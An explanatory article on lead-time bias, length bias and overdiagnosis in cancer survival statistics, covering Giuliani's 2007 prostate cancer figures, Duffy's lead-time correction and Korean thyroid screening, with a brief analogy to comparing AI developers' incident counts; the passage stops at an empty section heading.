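# Lead-time bias in cancer survival statistics and the comparison of AI developers' safety records

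## Giuliani's prostate cancer comparison and the rates it confused

Cancer survival is measured from diagnosis. If a country's doctors find tumours earlier, it will therefore report longer survival even if every patient dies on the same day as before, an effect epidemiologists call lead-time bias. If its doctors also find tumours that would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis, reported survival rises further because those patients are counted but do not die of the disease. More generally, when two parties search for something with different effort, their published figures reflect how hard each one looked as well as what they were looking for. The same problem arises when hospitals count complications and when AI developers count their systems' failures.

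A much-cited example is a radio advertisement for Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York then seeking the Republican nomination for president, which began airing in New Hampshire on 29 October 2007. Giuliani had recovered from prostate cancer some years before. He told listeners that his chance of surviving it had been 82% in the United States, and that in England it would have been "only 44 percent under socialized medicine". He had been using the numbers since a speech in early August, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Rudy's Unhealthy Stats* (2007), and no reporter challenged them until the advertisement ran.

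### Where the 82% and the 44% came from

In *A Bogus Cancer Statistic*, written for the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, Robertson and Henig (2007) traced the figures to an article in the summer 2007 issue of City Journal, the magazine of a conservative think tank. Its author, David Gratzer, a psychiatrist who advised the Giuliani campaign on health care, gave survival rates of 81.2% for the United States and 44.3% for England without citing a source. When asked for one, he named a 2000 report that Gerard Anderson and Peter Hussey of Johns Hopkins University had written for The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health research.

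That report contains no survival rates. It has a chart for the single year 1997, in which American doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 136 of every 100,000 men and 26 of every 100,000 men died of it. For the United Kingdom the numbers were 49 and 28. Gratzer divided the deaths by the diagnoses and took the remainder to be the survivors:

- United States: 1 − 26/136 = 81%
- United Kingdom: 1 − 28/49 = 43%

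The 44% should have been 43%, as Giuliani later acknowledged, and it covered the whole United Kingdom, not just England. These errors matter less than the kind of number the division produces, which takes four terms to explain.

**Incidence** is the number of new cases that doctors diagnose in a population per unit of time. The 136 and the 49 are incidence rates, which depend on both how much disease there is and how hard doctors look for it. The Commonwealth Fund attributed the high American figure to more screening.

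The **mortality rate** is the number of deaths from a disease in a given period, divided by the whole population. The 26 and the 28 are mortality rates. Their denominator is all men, sick or well, so extra diagnoses do not change it.

**Five-year survival** is the share of diagnosed patients still alive five years after diagnosis. To measure it, a cancer registry has to follow the men diagnosed in a given period. Official figures usually give "relative" survival, which corrects for patients, especially old ones, who would have died of something else anyway.

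**Case fatality** is the share of people with a condition who die from it, normally within a stated time. The CDC textbook *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice* distinguishes it in its glossary from the death-to-case ratio, which is the number of deaths from a disease in a period divided by the number of new cases found in the same period. The deaths in this ratio need not have occurred among those cases, as they must for case fatality. Gratzer computed a death-to-case ratio, subtracted it from one, and called the result a survival rate.

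### Why one year's deaths over one year's diagnoses is not survival

Most of the men who died of prostate cancer in 1997 had been diagnosed in earlier years. The disease often progresses slowly, and a man may die of it ten or fifteen years after his diagnosis. Hussey told Robertson and Henig that the chart showed "two different populations", one receiving a diagnosis and the other dying. Calculating a true five-year survival rate would have required following the men diagnosed in 1997 until 2002. Gratzer conceded to Robertson and Henig that his number "technically wasn't a survival rate".

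The mismatch distorts the result most when the diagnosis rate is changing quickly, as it was in the 1990s. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (2003) shows that new prostate cancer registrations in England rose from 47.2 per 100,000 men in 1990 to 71.2 in 1997. Most of the men who died of the disease in 1997 belonged to the smaller groups diagnosed in earlier years, but Gratzer's method divides their deaths by the larger number of new diagnoses, so the result does not show what share of either group died.

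Since 1976, cancer registries have had a legitimate use for the ratio, which is to check their own records. If more people die of a cancer in a year than the registry has recorded as new patients, the registry is probably missing cases, and Gratzer's formula gives a survival rate below zero. Ellis, Belot and colleagues (2019), in *The Mortality-to-Incidence Ratio Is Not a Valid Proxy for Cancer Survival*, tested the formula on good data by comparing its results with properly measured five-year survival in England for 19 cancers in men and 20 in women. For patients diagnosed in 2009, the two differed by less than 5 percentage points in only 12 of the 39 comparisons, and by 15 points or more in another 12. For cervical cancer the gap was 32 points. In principle, the formula is most accurate for cancers that kill quickly, because the dead and the newly diagnosed are then mostly the same people,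 but prostate cancer usually doesn't kill quickly.

It also has no time span. Rowan, Rachet and colleagues (2008), in *Survival from prostate cancer in England and Wales up to 2001*, followed more than 200,000 men. Five-year relative survival was 43% for men diagnosed in 1986–1990, the same as Gratzer's number, and ten-year survival was close to it, at 41%, for those diagnosed in 1991–1995. But five-year survival was 68% for men diagnosed in 1996–1999, the group that includes the 1997 patients in his denominator, so his method understated survival. It also understated American survival. The advertisement gave 82%, but the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2010* puts four-year relative survival for men diagnosed in 1997 at 97.9%.

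### The official rates of the time

The official five-year survival rates when the advertisement ran were 98.4% in the United States and 74.4% in England. At a press conference on 2 November, Giuliani defended his figures as "absolutely accurate" for 2000, the year he chose his treatment. Robertson and Henig's follow-up, *Bogus Cancer Stats, Again* (2007), gives the official rates for men diagnosed in the mid-1990s as 95.4% and 59.8%. The American advantage in recorded survival was therefore real and large, but the 24-point gap when the advertisement ran was well short of the 38 points in the advertisement.

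The two countries' mortality rates were much closer. In PolitiFact's check of the advertisement, Lorelei Mucci, a prostate cancer epidemiologist at Harvard, said that mortality was the more accurate basis for comparison and that the rates were "essentially quite similar" (Greene, 2007).

| Measure | United States | UK or England | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New diagnoses per 100,000 men, 1997 | 136 | 49 | The Commonwealth Fund |
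| Deaths per 100,000 men, 1997 | 26 | 28 | The Commonwealth Fund |
| Deaths per 100,000 men, 2002 | 12.0 | 15.6 | Robertson and Henig |
| Deaths per 100,000 men, as quoted in October 2007 | 15.8 | 17.9 | Greene |
| Five-year survival, men diagnosed in the mid-1990s | 95.4% | 59.8% | *Bogus Cancer Stats, Again* |
| Five-year survival, latest official rates in 2007 | 98.4% | 74.4% | Robertson and Henig |

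The three pairs of mortality rates differ so much partly because they come from different years and partly because they use different age standards. Prostate cancer kills mainly old men, so a country with more old men will have more deaths even if its care is identical. To remove that effect, statisticians reweight each country's rates to a common "standard" population, but several standards are in use, and one with few old people gives low rates for a disease of old age. Comparisons within a row are therefore much safer than comparisons between rows. British mortality is higher in all three rows, by 8% in the first and by a nontrivial 30% in the second.

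Age standards may also have distorted Gratzer's ratio. The chart he used shows 49 British diagnoses per 100,000 in 1997, while Hansard lists 71.2 for England that year on the European standard. Rowan and colleagues report that mortality in England and Wales peaked at 31 per 100,000 in 1993 and then fell slightly, so the 28 deaths per 100,000 in Gratzer's ratio also appear to be on the European standard. If so, the consistent calculation is 1 − 28/71.2, which raises British "survival" from 43% to 61% without any change in patients' outcomes.

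### Gratzer's defence

Gratzer answered his critics twice. In City Journal's *Malignant Rumor*, published two days after the advertisement first aired, he called his figure a "snapshot" of deaths among people with a disease in a given interval, whereas official rates are based on tracking patients for five years. He repeated that 57% of Britons diagnosed with prostate cancer died of it. He said that critics who cited the similar mortality rates had missed the point, because far more Americans than Britons are diagnosed, and what matters to a patient is his chances once he is diagnosed.

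*Bogus Cancer Stats, Again* quotes Marie Diener-West, a professor of biostatistics at Johns Hopkins, calling the calculation "very misleading". Peter Albertsen, chief of urology at the University of Connecticut Health Center, called it "complete nonsense". The Commonwealth Fund said that nobody can calculate length of survival from incidence and mortality rates.

The whole disagreement depends on his point about mortality. If Americans developed dangerous prostate cancer almost three times as often as Britons, near-equal mortality would mean that American doctors were saving most of the men whom British doctors lose. But if the two countries had about the same amount of dangerous disease, and American doctors found many harmless tumours that British doctors never look for, incidence and mortality would be the same as in the first case and would be no evidence of the quality of care. The four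 numbers from 1997 are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

American doctors had screened healthy men since the late 1980s with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. The test was rare in Britain. *Survey of the rate of PSA testing in general practice* (Melia and Moss, 2001) found that 3.5% of some 160,000 men over 45 had the test during 1999. Many older men have prostate cancer that a test could find. Andrew Vickers, a researcher at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, told Greene that autopsies show prostate cancer in about 40% of 70-year-old men who die of other causes.

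The most telling comparison is between England before and after PSA testing spread there in the 1990s. The health system was "socialized" throughout, yet a man's chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer between his sixtieth and eightieth birthdays rose from 5% to 9%, and five-year survival rose from 43% to 68% in about a decade. Mortality fell only slightly from its 1993 peak. Rowan and colleagues found no widely available new treatment for early disease that could explain such a large rise in survival, and judged that it most likely reflected the diagnosis of men without symptoms. Some of the higher American incidence may still be genuine, since incidence is much higher among African Americans than among white Americans, but it would be hard to explain a threefold difference that way.

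Gratzer took up the screening objection in his second reply, *Rudy Is Right In Data Duel About Cancer*. He listed four sets of figures, including his own, and correctly observed that all four favoured the United States by a wide margin. But all four put diagnosed men in the denominator, so extra diagnosis biases each of them in the same direction and their agreement adds little evidence. He also asked why Britons were not screened more, and blamed rationing in public systems. That is a fair question about British policy, but it assumes that PSA screening saves lives. Randomised trials had not yet settled whether it does in 2007, and high survival among screened men could not answer that question.

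### Two different distortions

The advertisement's 44% and 82% were not five-year survival rates, but some of its best-known critics have treated them as if they were. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*, explain the gap between them by lead time and overdiagnosis. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, in *Knowing Your Chances*, go further and write that 28 of the 49 British men "died within five years", which nobody had measured. Their explanation of why American survival rates are high is sound, but it applies to the official rates of 98.4% and 74.4%, which the advertisement did not use.

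The gap between 82% and 44% came mainly from the number of diagnoses. If the United States had the British 49 diagnoses instead of 136, but still had 26 deaths, its "survival" figure would drop from 81% to 47%, four points above the British one. British "survival" would rise from 43% to 79% with 136 diagnoses and the same 28 deaths.

Earlier diagnosis alone would have changed the ratio of deaths to diagnoses only temporarily. If a test finds every tumour three years sooner but finds no additional ones, diagnoses surge while the test is being adopted, because cases from later years are diagnosed early, and then fall back to roughly their old level. Deaths per year do not change, so the ratio returns to about where it began. By 1997 American screening was around ten years old. Some of the surge may have remained in the figures, but a lasting excess of diagnoses requires finding tumours that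 would otherwise never have been found.

Official survival rates, by contrast, measure time from diagnosis. Diagnosing a man three years earlier permanently adds three years to his recorded survival, whether or not he lives longer. Lead time in the strict sense therefore affects the comparison of 98.4% with 74.4%, as does overdiagnosis.

Comparisons between AI developers raise the same difficulty. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way its developer counts as a failure, and developers differ on what counts. Suppose two developers use the same definition and their systems are used equally heavily. One searches its records closely and reports 136 incidents, 26 of them serious. The other mostly waits for complaints and reports 49, of which 28 are serious. The first developer looks almost three times worse by total count but three times better by the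 share of incidents that are serious, 19% against 57%. Which of these figures, if any, reflects a difference between the systems, and what would an outsider need to know about the two searches before comparing them?

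## Lead-time bias and how survival figures are corrected for it

How much of a survival gap comes from earlier diagnosis depends on the lead time, which is how much sooner screening led to the diagnosis. Medical records don't contain this number, because once a tumour found by screening has been removed, nobody can observe when it would have caused symptoms. Researchers have to estimate the lead time, usually for a whole group of patients at once.

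### Sojourn time, lead time and the shifted curve

A fatal cancer becomes detectable by a test, then causes symptoms, and then kills the patient. The **sojourn time** is the period when a test could detect the cancer but it has not yet caused symptoms. The **lead time** is how much earlier a test leads to a diagnosis than symptoms would have. It is usually shorter than the sojourn time because screening is periodic and sometimes misses tumours.

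In a hypothetical case from *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* (2024), two people develop cancer at 60 and die at 70. A screening test finds one person's cancer at 63, and the other person is diagnosed at 66, when symptoms appear. The lead time is three years. If a test could have found the tumour from the age of 62, the sojourn time was four years. Only the screened patient counts as a five-year survivor, although both lived equally long.

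Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and their co-authors use a starker example, which the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* reproduces. A man learns that he has lung cancer at 67, after a persistent cough and weight loss, and dies at 70. Five-year survival among patients like him is 0%. If a test had found their cancer at 60 and they had still died at 70, it would be 100%. The change is so large because everyone in the example dies at the same age. Survival would stay at 0% with a lead time of one year and rise to 100% with any lead time of more than two years.

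In a real population deaths are spread out, so the effect is more gradual. Let S₀(t) be the share of patients still alive t years after a diagnosis based on symptoms. If doctors find every case L years earlier and nobody's date of death changes, the observed survival S(t) is:

- S(t) = 1 when t is less than L
- S(t) = S₀(t − L) when t is L or more

The whole survival curve moves L years to the right. It is flat at first because a patient who would have lived long enough to develop symptoms cannot die of the cancer before they appear. Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues (2014) call this flat period a guarantee time in *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival*. With a lead time of three years, five-year survival equals the previous two-year survival. If patients die at a constant rate of 0.2 per year, five-year survival rises from 37% to 67%. The same shift affects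 any interval that starts at detection, including the time from a developer's discovery of an AI incident to the resulting harm.

*Evaluating Semi-Markov Processes and Other Epidemiological Time-to-Event Models* (2025) gives an equivalent version using death rates, which are zero until the lead time has passed and then follow their original course. It calls this approach highly simplistic and says that a useful value for the lead time may be hard to determine.

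### Why diagnoses surge when screening starts

Suppose that 100 people a year develop symptoms of some cancer, and that a new test can find every case up to three years beforehand. In the first year, doctors diagnose the 300 people whose symptoms were due in the next three years, plus 100 who become detectable during the year, making 400 diagnoses instead of 100. From the second year on they diagnose 100 a year again, because only newly detectable cases are left to find. The extra 300 stay in the running total as long as screening continues, but they fall from 30% of the total expected without screening after ten years to 15% after twenty. If screening stops, nobody receives a diagnosis for three years and the running total returns to what it would have been.

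Stephen Duffy, a statistician at Queen Mary University of London, and a colleague modelled a more realistic version in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* (Duffy and Parmar, 2013). They simulated screening all women aged 50 to 69 every two years for twenty years, in a population like that of England and Wales in the late 1980s. They set the average lead time at 40 months and assumed no overdiagnosis. In the first year, diagnoses among women in their fifties rose from 4,540 to 20,756. By the tenth year, diagnoses among women in their seventies had fallen from 5,452 to 3,268, because screening had already found many of their cancers.

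Among all women aged 50 to 79, the cumulative excess was 62% after five years, 25% after ten and 14% after twenty. The absolute excess stayed between about 39,000 and 51,000 cases over this period, so most of the decline in the percentage came from the growing denominator. Ten years after screening ended, the excess was 1%. Researchers who counted only the screened ages would still have seen 15%, because much of the later shortfall occurs in older women.

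Lead time alone can raise the number of diagnoses for many years after screening begins, so a rise during that period is weak evidence of overdiagnosis. Duffy and Parmar point to a Norwegian study that found 18% more diagnoses than expected about ten years into a national breast screening programme. Their model, adjusted for attendance, predicts a 19% excess from this effect alone. Zahl objected that a later fall in diagnoses need not come from earlier detection, because women who have had a breast removed or take anti-oestrogen drugs are less likely to develop breast cancer.

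### Duffy's correction

In 2008 Duffy and colleagues proposed a way to remove lead time from survival data using only each patient's follow-up time and an average sojourn time. They assume that sojourn times follow an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean 1/λ, so a detectable tumour is as likely to cause symptoms in the next month whether it has been detectable for a week or for five years.

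Under this assumption, the time remaining when a test finds the tumour has the same distribution as the sojourn time, so the mean lead time of screen-detected patients is also 1/λ, as *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* notes. Each patient's lead time is only part of her sojourn time, but periodic tests catch a disproportionate number of cancers with long sojourn times, and under an exponential distribution the two effects cancel out.

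Take a woman who is alive t years after a screening test found her cancer, and call her unknown lead time L. If L is shorter than t, early diagnosis added L years to her recorded survival. If L is longer than t, she would still have no symptoms, and early diagnosis accounts for all t years. The amount to subtract is the smaller of L and t. To find its average, add up the probability, at each moment s before t, that her symptoms would not yet have appeared. This probability is e^(−λs), so:

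E[min(L, t)] = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λs) ds = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

The calculation is different for a woman who died of breast cancer at t, because her cancer would have caused symptoms before it killed her. Her lead time must have been shorter than t, and the correction subtracts the average of the lead times that meet this condition:

E[L | L < t] = 1/λ − t·e^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λt))

With a mean sojourn time of four years, λ is 0.25, and the two formulas give these results:

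| Years since screen diagnosis | Subtract if alive | Years left | Subtract if dead | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 11.4 |

When follow-up is short compared with the mean sojourn time, the correction removes most of it. *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes* (Abdulaal, Arhi and Ziprin, 2020) applied the correction to bowel cancer patients with a mean sojourn time of 4.86 years and an average follow-up of 383 days. For a patient still alive after 383 days, the formula removes about 90% of the recorded time.

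The correction leaves the deaths unchanged but moves each screened patient to an earlier point in the follow-up, when fewer patients in either group had died. *Method of primary breast cancer detection and the disease-free interval* (De Munck, Eijkelboom and colleagues, 2023) shows this with recurrences instead of deaths, in 6,215 Dutch women diagnosed in 2005. After ten years, 84.5% of those with screen-detected cancer had no recurrence, against 75.1% of the others. With a mean sojourn time of 4.3 years, the correction shortens ten years of follow-up to 6.1, and at 6.1 years the figures were 84.7% and 80.6%. The gap fell from 9.4 points to 4.1, almost entirely because the comparison group had had less time for its cancers to return.

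### The German breast cancer study

Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues (2024), in *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany*, applied the correction to deaths from any cause. They used the cancer registry of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, which records how each tumour was found. Their data covered 32,169 women diagnosed between 2000 and 2022 at ages 50 to 69, with a median follow-up of 8.3 years. Of the 9,329 women whose cancer was found by mammography screening, 9% died during follow-up, compared with 39% of the 2,334 whose cancer was found through symptoms.

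They report the difference as a hazard ratio, the death rate in the screened group divided by the rate in the symptomatic group. Before correction it was 0.23, so screened patients died at less than a quarter of the rate of symptomatic patients. They corrected for lead time using three published sets of sojourn times, from Sweden, the Netherlands and South Korea, both with and without adjusting for age, tumour stage and tumour grade.

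| Mean sojourn time assumed | Hazard ratio, lead time only | Hazard ratio, also adjusted for age, stage and grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 years (ages 50–59), 3.1 years (60–69) | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 3.7 years (ages 50–59), 3.9 years (60–69) | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 4.6 years | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Lead time alone explains a modest part of the raw gap. Correcting for it with the Swedish values, which Schumann and colleagues used for their main analysis, changes the death rate among screened patients from 77% lower to 64% lower. *Survival Benefits and Less Intensive Treatment for Women with Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2025) cites official Australian figures that changed similarly, from a 77% to a 57% lower risk of dying of breast cancer, although the comparison group was women who had never been screened.

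The remaining gap is large partly because the German comparison group was unusually ill. In this "symptomatic" group, 18% of women already had stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant organs, compared with 1% of the screened group. The registry counts women who found a lump by self-examination separately, and 27% of them died, compared with 39% of the symptomatic group. Doctors had not recorded how the cancer was detected in another 12,827 women.

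Adjusting for stage has a larger effect than correcting for lead time, but the result is harder to interpret. Finding cancers at an earlier stage is how screening is supposed to save lives, so comparing only women at the same stage removes much of any real benefit. It also corrects for some of the lead time twice, because a tumour found earlier is usually smaller. The 0.84 therefore indicates only whether screened patients still do better than their stage and lead time would predict, not how many deaths screening prevents. *Explaining the difference in prognosis between screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancers* (Allgood, Duffy and colleagues, 2011) found no remaining survival advantage among 19,411 English women after adjusting for lead time and for an index of tumour size, grade and spread to the lymph nodes.

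### Where the sojourn time comes from

The survival data do not contain the sojourn time, so researchers take it from other studies. In the German analysis, whether the last advantage is statistically significant depends on the value used. With the Dutch value of 4.6 years, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 1.01, so it just includes 1, which means no difference. Schumann and colleagues consider this value the most suitable for Germany because it comes from women of the same ages who were also screened every two years. De Munck and colleagues took their value of 4.3 years from the same Dutch research and deliberately chose a high figure to avoid showing an apparent benefit that came only from correcting too little.

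For some cancers, there are hardly any published estimates of mean sojourn time to use. *Impact of Barrett oesophagus diagnoses and endoscopies on oesophageal cancer survival* tried values from two to seven years because the true value is unknown. For a patient alive at five years, Duffy's formula would subtract 1.8 years if the mean sojourn time were two years and 3.6 years if it were seven.

In *What might explain deprivation-specific differences in the excess hazard*, Morris, Woods and Rachet (2016) tried to allow for the uncertainty by drawing ten random sets of lead times for their English patients and combining the results. The draws represent variation between women, but all ten sets assumed a mean lead time of four years, so an error in that mean would affect them all.

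A recent study from Slovenia suggests that the usual lead-time values may be too long. In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026) estimated lead time from the rise in diagnoses. Slovenia introduced breast screening region by region from 2008, so they could compare women who had been invited with women who had not. They looked for the lead times that best converted the pattern of diagnoses in the invited group back into the pattern in the uninvited group. When they assumed that every cancer would eventually cause symptoms, the mean lead time was 3.8 years. When they allowed for cancers that never would, the model fitted the data better and the mean fell to 1.8 years, with 30% of screen-detected cancers estimated to be ones that would never cause symptoms.

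The 3.8-year estimate was long because the model had to treat overdiagnosed cancers as very early diagnoses. It is close to the values researchers normally use in Duffy's formula. The similarity may be a coincidence, since those values come from other kinds of data, but some published corrections for lead time could also be removing the effect of overdiagnosis. With a mean lead time of 1.8 years, the formula would subtract 1.7 years from the survival time of a patient alive at five years, instead of 2.9.

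### One value for every patient

The correction also gives every patient with the same follow-up and outcome the same lead time, whatever the size of her tumour. An alternative is to model how tumours grow. In *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme*, Tomšič, Zadnik and colleagues (2025) drew a lead time for each woman based on the size of her tumour and her screening history. The median was 1.23 years, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.48 to 2.53. An exponential distribution with Vratanar and Pohar Perme's mean of 1.8 years has a median of 1.25, so two quite different methods give almost the same median for the same programme. The growth model still relied on growth parameters from Sweden, because Slovenia lacked tumour sizes for cancers found between screenings.

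Estimating lead time individually seems to matter less for averages than for subgroups. Schumann and colleagues cite a Swedish comparison in which individual estimates and Duffy's method gave similar results for screened patients as a whole, but Duffy's method subtracted too much lead time for women with larger tumours. Using a single value to compare groups whose tumours differ greatly in size would therefore be risky.

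The corrected survival figure also depends on the formula. Roso-Llorach and colleagues applied four correction methods to 652 Catalan women with screen-detected breast cancer, using a mean of four years throughout. Observed five-year survival was 97.4%. Duffy's method lowered it to 92.3%, and the other three gave between 94.2% and 94.9%. None of these figures is very reliable, because only 19 of the women had died of breast cancer, and under Duffy's formula a living patient needs about eight and a half years of real follow-up to count as having survived five.

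Because there were few deaths, they also simulated 100,000 women whose true lead times they knew. Duffy's correction came within about 1 to 3 percentage points of the true survival curve on average, much closer than the oldest of the four methods. But the simulated sojourn times were exponential, with means of two to four years. This is the correction's main assumption, so the test shows that the correction works well when sojourn times are exponential, which may not be true of real tumours.

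Even the longer estimates of lead time are too short to explain everything attributed to it. Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, told the National Cancer Institute about an oncologist who was sure that mammography had greatly helped his breast cancer patients. Twenty years earlier they had died within five years, and now they were still coming back after fifteen. Berry replied that lead-time bias could completely explain the difference. But with a mean lead time of four years, only about 8% of screen-detected patients would gain ten years from it. Better treatment probably accounts for some of the rest, and so does the kind of tumour that screening finds. In *A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit*, Chen, Yen and Tabár (2012) found that correcting Swedish trial data for lead time and the over-representation of slow-growing cancers cut the apparent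 reduction in breast cancer deaths from 57% to 30%. They attributed about 12 points of the difference to lead time and 15 to the slow-growing cancers.

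## Length-time bias and overdiagnosis

A test given at intervals finds slow-growing cancers more often than fast-growing ones, because slow cancers are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. Epidemiologists call this length-time bias, or length bias. Oke and Fanshawe, in *Cancer statistics*, compare it to estimating how much people drink by walking into a pub at a random moment. The visitor meets almost everyone who stays all night but few who stop for a quick half-pint. If the people who stay longer drink more, the estimate will be too high.

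### Why a single check finds mostly slow cases

Suppose that 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones become detectable in a population every year. The fast ones are detectable for one year before they cause symptoms, and the slow ones for four. On any day there are then about 100 detectable fast tumours, all from the past year, and 400 slow ones from the past four years. A perfect test given to everyone that day finds 500 tumours, and 80% of them are slow, although only half of all new tumours are. The mean sojourn time is 2.5 years for all tumours but 3.4 years for those the test finds.

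In general, if sojourn times have density f(t) and mean μ, their density among the cases found at one check is t·f(t)/μ. Each duration counts in proportion to its length. *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025), which uses this formula for studies that enrol people who are already ill, states the main condition: new cases must begin at a steady average rate. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, show that the mean of such a distribution is E[T²]/E[T]. With σ² as the variance of the sojourn times, this equals:

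mean sojourn time among detected cases = μ + σ²/μ

In the example σ² is 2.25, so the mean for detected cases is 2.5 + 2.25/2.5 = 3.4 years. The bias disappears only if every case lasts equally long. With exponential sojourn times, which the usual lead-time correction assumes, σ equals μ and detected cases last twice as long on average as all cases.

Testing more often reduces the bias. In the same example, a perfect test every two years finds all the slow tumours and half the fast ones, so two thirds of the tumours it finds are slow. The tumours that cause symptoms between tests are all fast. A perfect test every year finds every tumour, which removes the bias.

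Length bias raises survival among screened patients only if slow tumours are also less deadly. Roso-Llorach and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for breast cancer. Suppose that 80% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours are alive five years after symptoms would have appeared. Survival is then 60% among all patients but 72% among those found by the single check, even though counting from when symptoms would have appeared removes their lead time.

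Length bias mainly distorts comparisons between screened and symptomatic patients, while lead time and overdiagnosis also distort national survival rates. Oke and Fanshawe list length bias among the problems with comparing countries, but if every tumour would eventually cause symptoms, uneven detection only changes which group a patient belongs to. A national survival rate includes both groups, so uneven detection doesn't change it.

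### Cases that would never have caused symptoms

Overdiagnosis adds patients who would otherwise never have been diagnosed, whereas lead time means that survival is measured from an earlier date for the same patients. Duffy and Parmar describe overdiagnosed cases as those whose lead time exceeds the patient's remaining years of life. The tumour may never grow, or it may grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. This is different from a false positive, because the pathologist is right that the tissue is cancerous. Doctors usually can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, and they rarely find out later because most of these patients are treated.

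Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine's *Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs* (2003) calls overdiagnosis "an extreme example of length bias". That is a fair description of how it arises, since a tumour that stays detectable for life gives a test the most chances to find it. The effect on the statistics is different, though, because overdiagnosis increases the number of patients. In this hypothetical population, 100 people a year develop a dangerous cancer and 60 of them die of it within five years:

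| Harmless cancers found | Total diagnoses | Deaths within five years | Five-year survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 100 | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| 300 | 400 | 60 | 85% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |

Oke and Fanshawe make a similar calculation with British prostate cancer figures. In 1971, before PSA testing, doctors diagnosed 30 cases per 100,000 men, and five-year survival was at most 38%. By 2016 there were 171 diagnoses per 100,000. If the 141 extra cases were all harmless and nothing else had changed, survival would have risen to 89%, which is close to the 85% in the latest official figures. They also get 89% if dangerous cancers increased from 30 to 45 per 100,000 and survival among those patients improved to 57%, so the survival rate alone can't show whether treatment improved.

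Autopsies show how common such cancers are. *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies of prostate cancer first found at autopsy, which estimated that 5% of men under 30 had the disease, rising to 59% of men over 79 (95% confidence interval 48% to 71%). Most of these cancers would never have caused symptoms. In 1981, before the PSA test was in use, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto predicted that if healthy men could be screened, recorded incidence would quickly rise by several hundred percent.

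Autopsy figures show how far diagnoses could rise as tests become more sensitive, but they don't directly measure how much overdiagnosis has occurred. Pathologists can examine the whole gland in thin slices, while a PSA test followed by a biopsy misses many small tumours.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

A natural experiment in overdiagnosis began in South Korea in 1999, when the government introduced a national cancer screening programme. The programme did not cover the thyroid, but clinics offered a neck ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold in about two decades while mortality remained stable. Nearly all the cancers that screening found were papillary tumours, most of which never cause symptoms. Welch argued in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks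 Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that if screening were saving lives, mortality would not have stayed flat.

Jung, Park and Kang (2025), in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*, give the national registry's figures. The last column below is the death-to-case ratio calculated from them:

| Year | New diagnoses | Diagnoses per 100,000 | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths per 1,000 diagnoses |
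| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 12,833 | 31.2 | 330 | 1.28 | 26 |
| 2008 | 27,373 | 62.0 | 347 | 1.22 | 13 |
| 2012 | 44,798 | 94.3 | 376 | 1.06 | 8 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 51.4 | 341 | 0.85 | 13 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 57.0 | 372 | 0.80 | 13 |

From 2005 to 2012 the diagnosis rate tripled and the number of deaths barely changed, so deaths per diagnosis fell by two thirds. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports a tenfold rise in the diagnosis rate from 1999 to 2012, from 6.3 to 63.4 per 100,000. Its rates are lower than those in the table because it uses a different age standard.

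After adjustment for age, mortality was falling rather than flat, so screening may have prevented some deaths. But even if screening caused the whole fall between 2005 and 2012, there were only 0.22 fewer deaths and 63 more diagnoses per 100,000 people, or one death avoided for about every 290 additional diagnoses. Almost all patients had treatment, and around two thirds had their whole thyroid removed, which means taking replacement hormones for life. In insurance records for more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11% developed an underactive parathyroid gland and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis.

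Income differences also suggest that most of the rise came from detection. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more screening and more thyroid cancer diagnoses than poorer Koreans, but lower mortality from the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, by contrast, richer people had both lower incidence and lower mortality. Wealth is unlikely to cause thyroid cancer while protecting people from dying of it, so the extra diagnoses probably came from screening.

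Some of the increase may still have been real. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, an American Thyroid Association publication, attributes the vast majority of it to small cancers found by ultrasound, but reports that the rate of clinically detected cancers also rose, by 18.7%.

### What happened when screening fell

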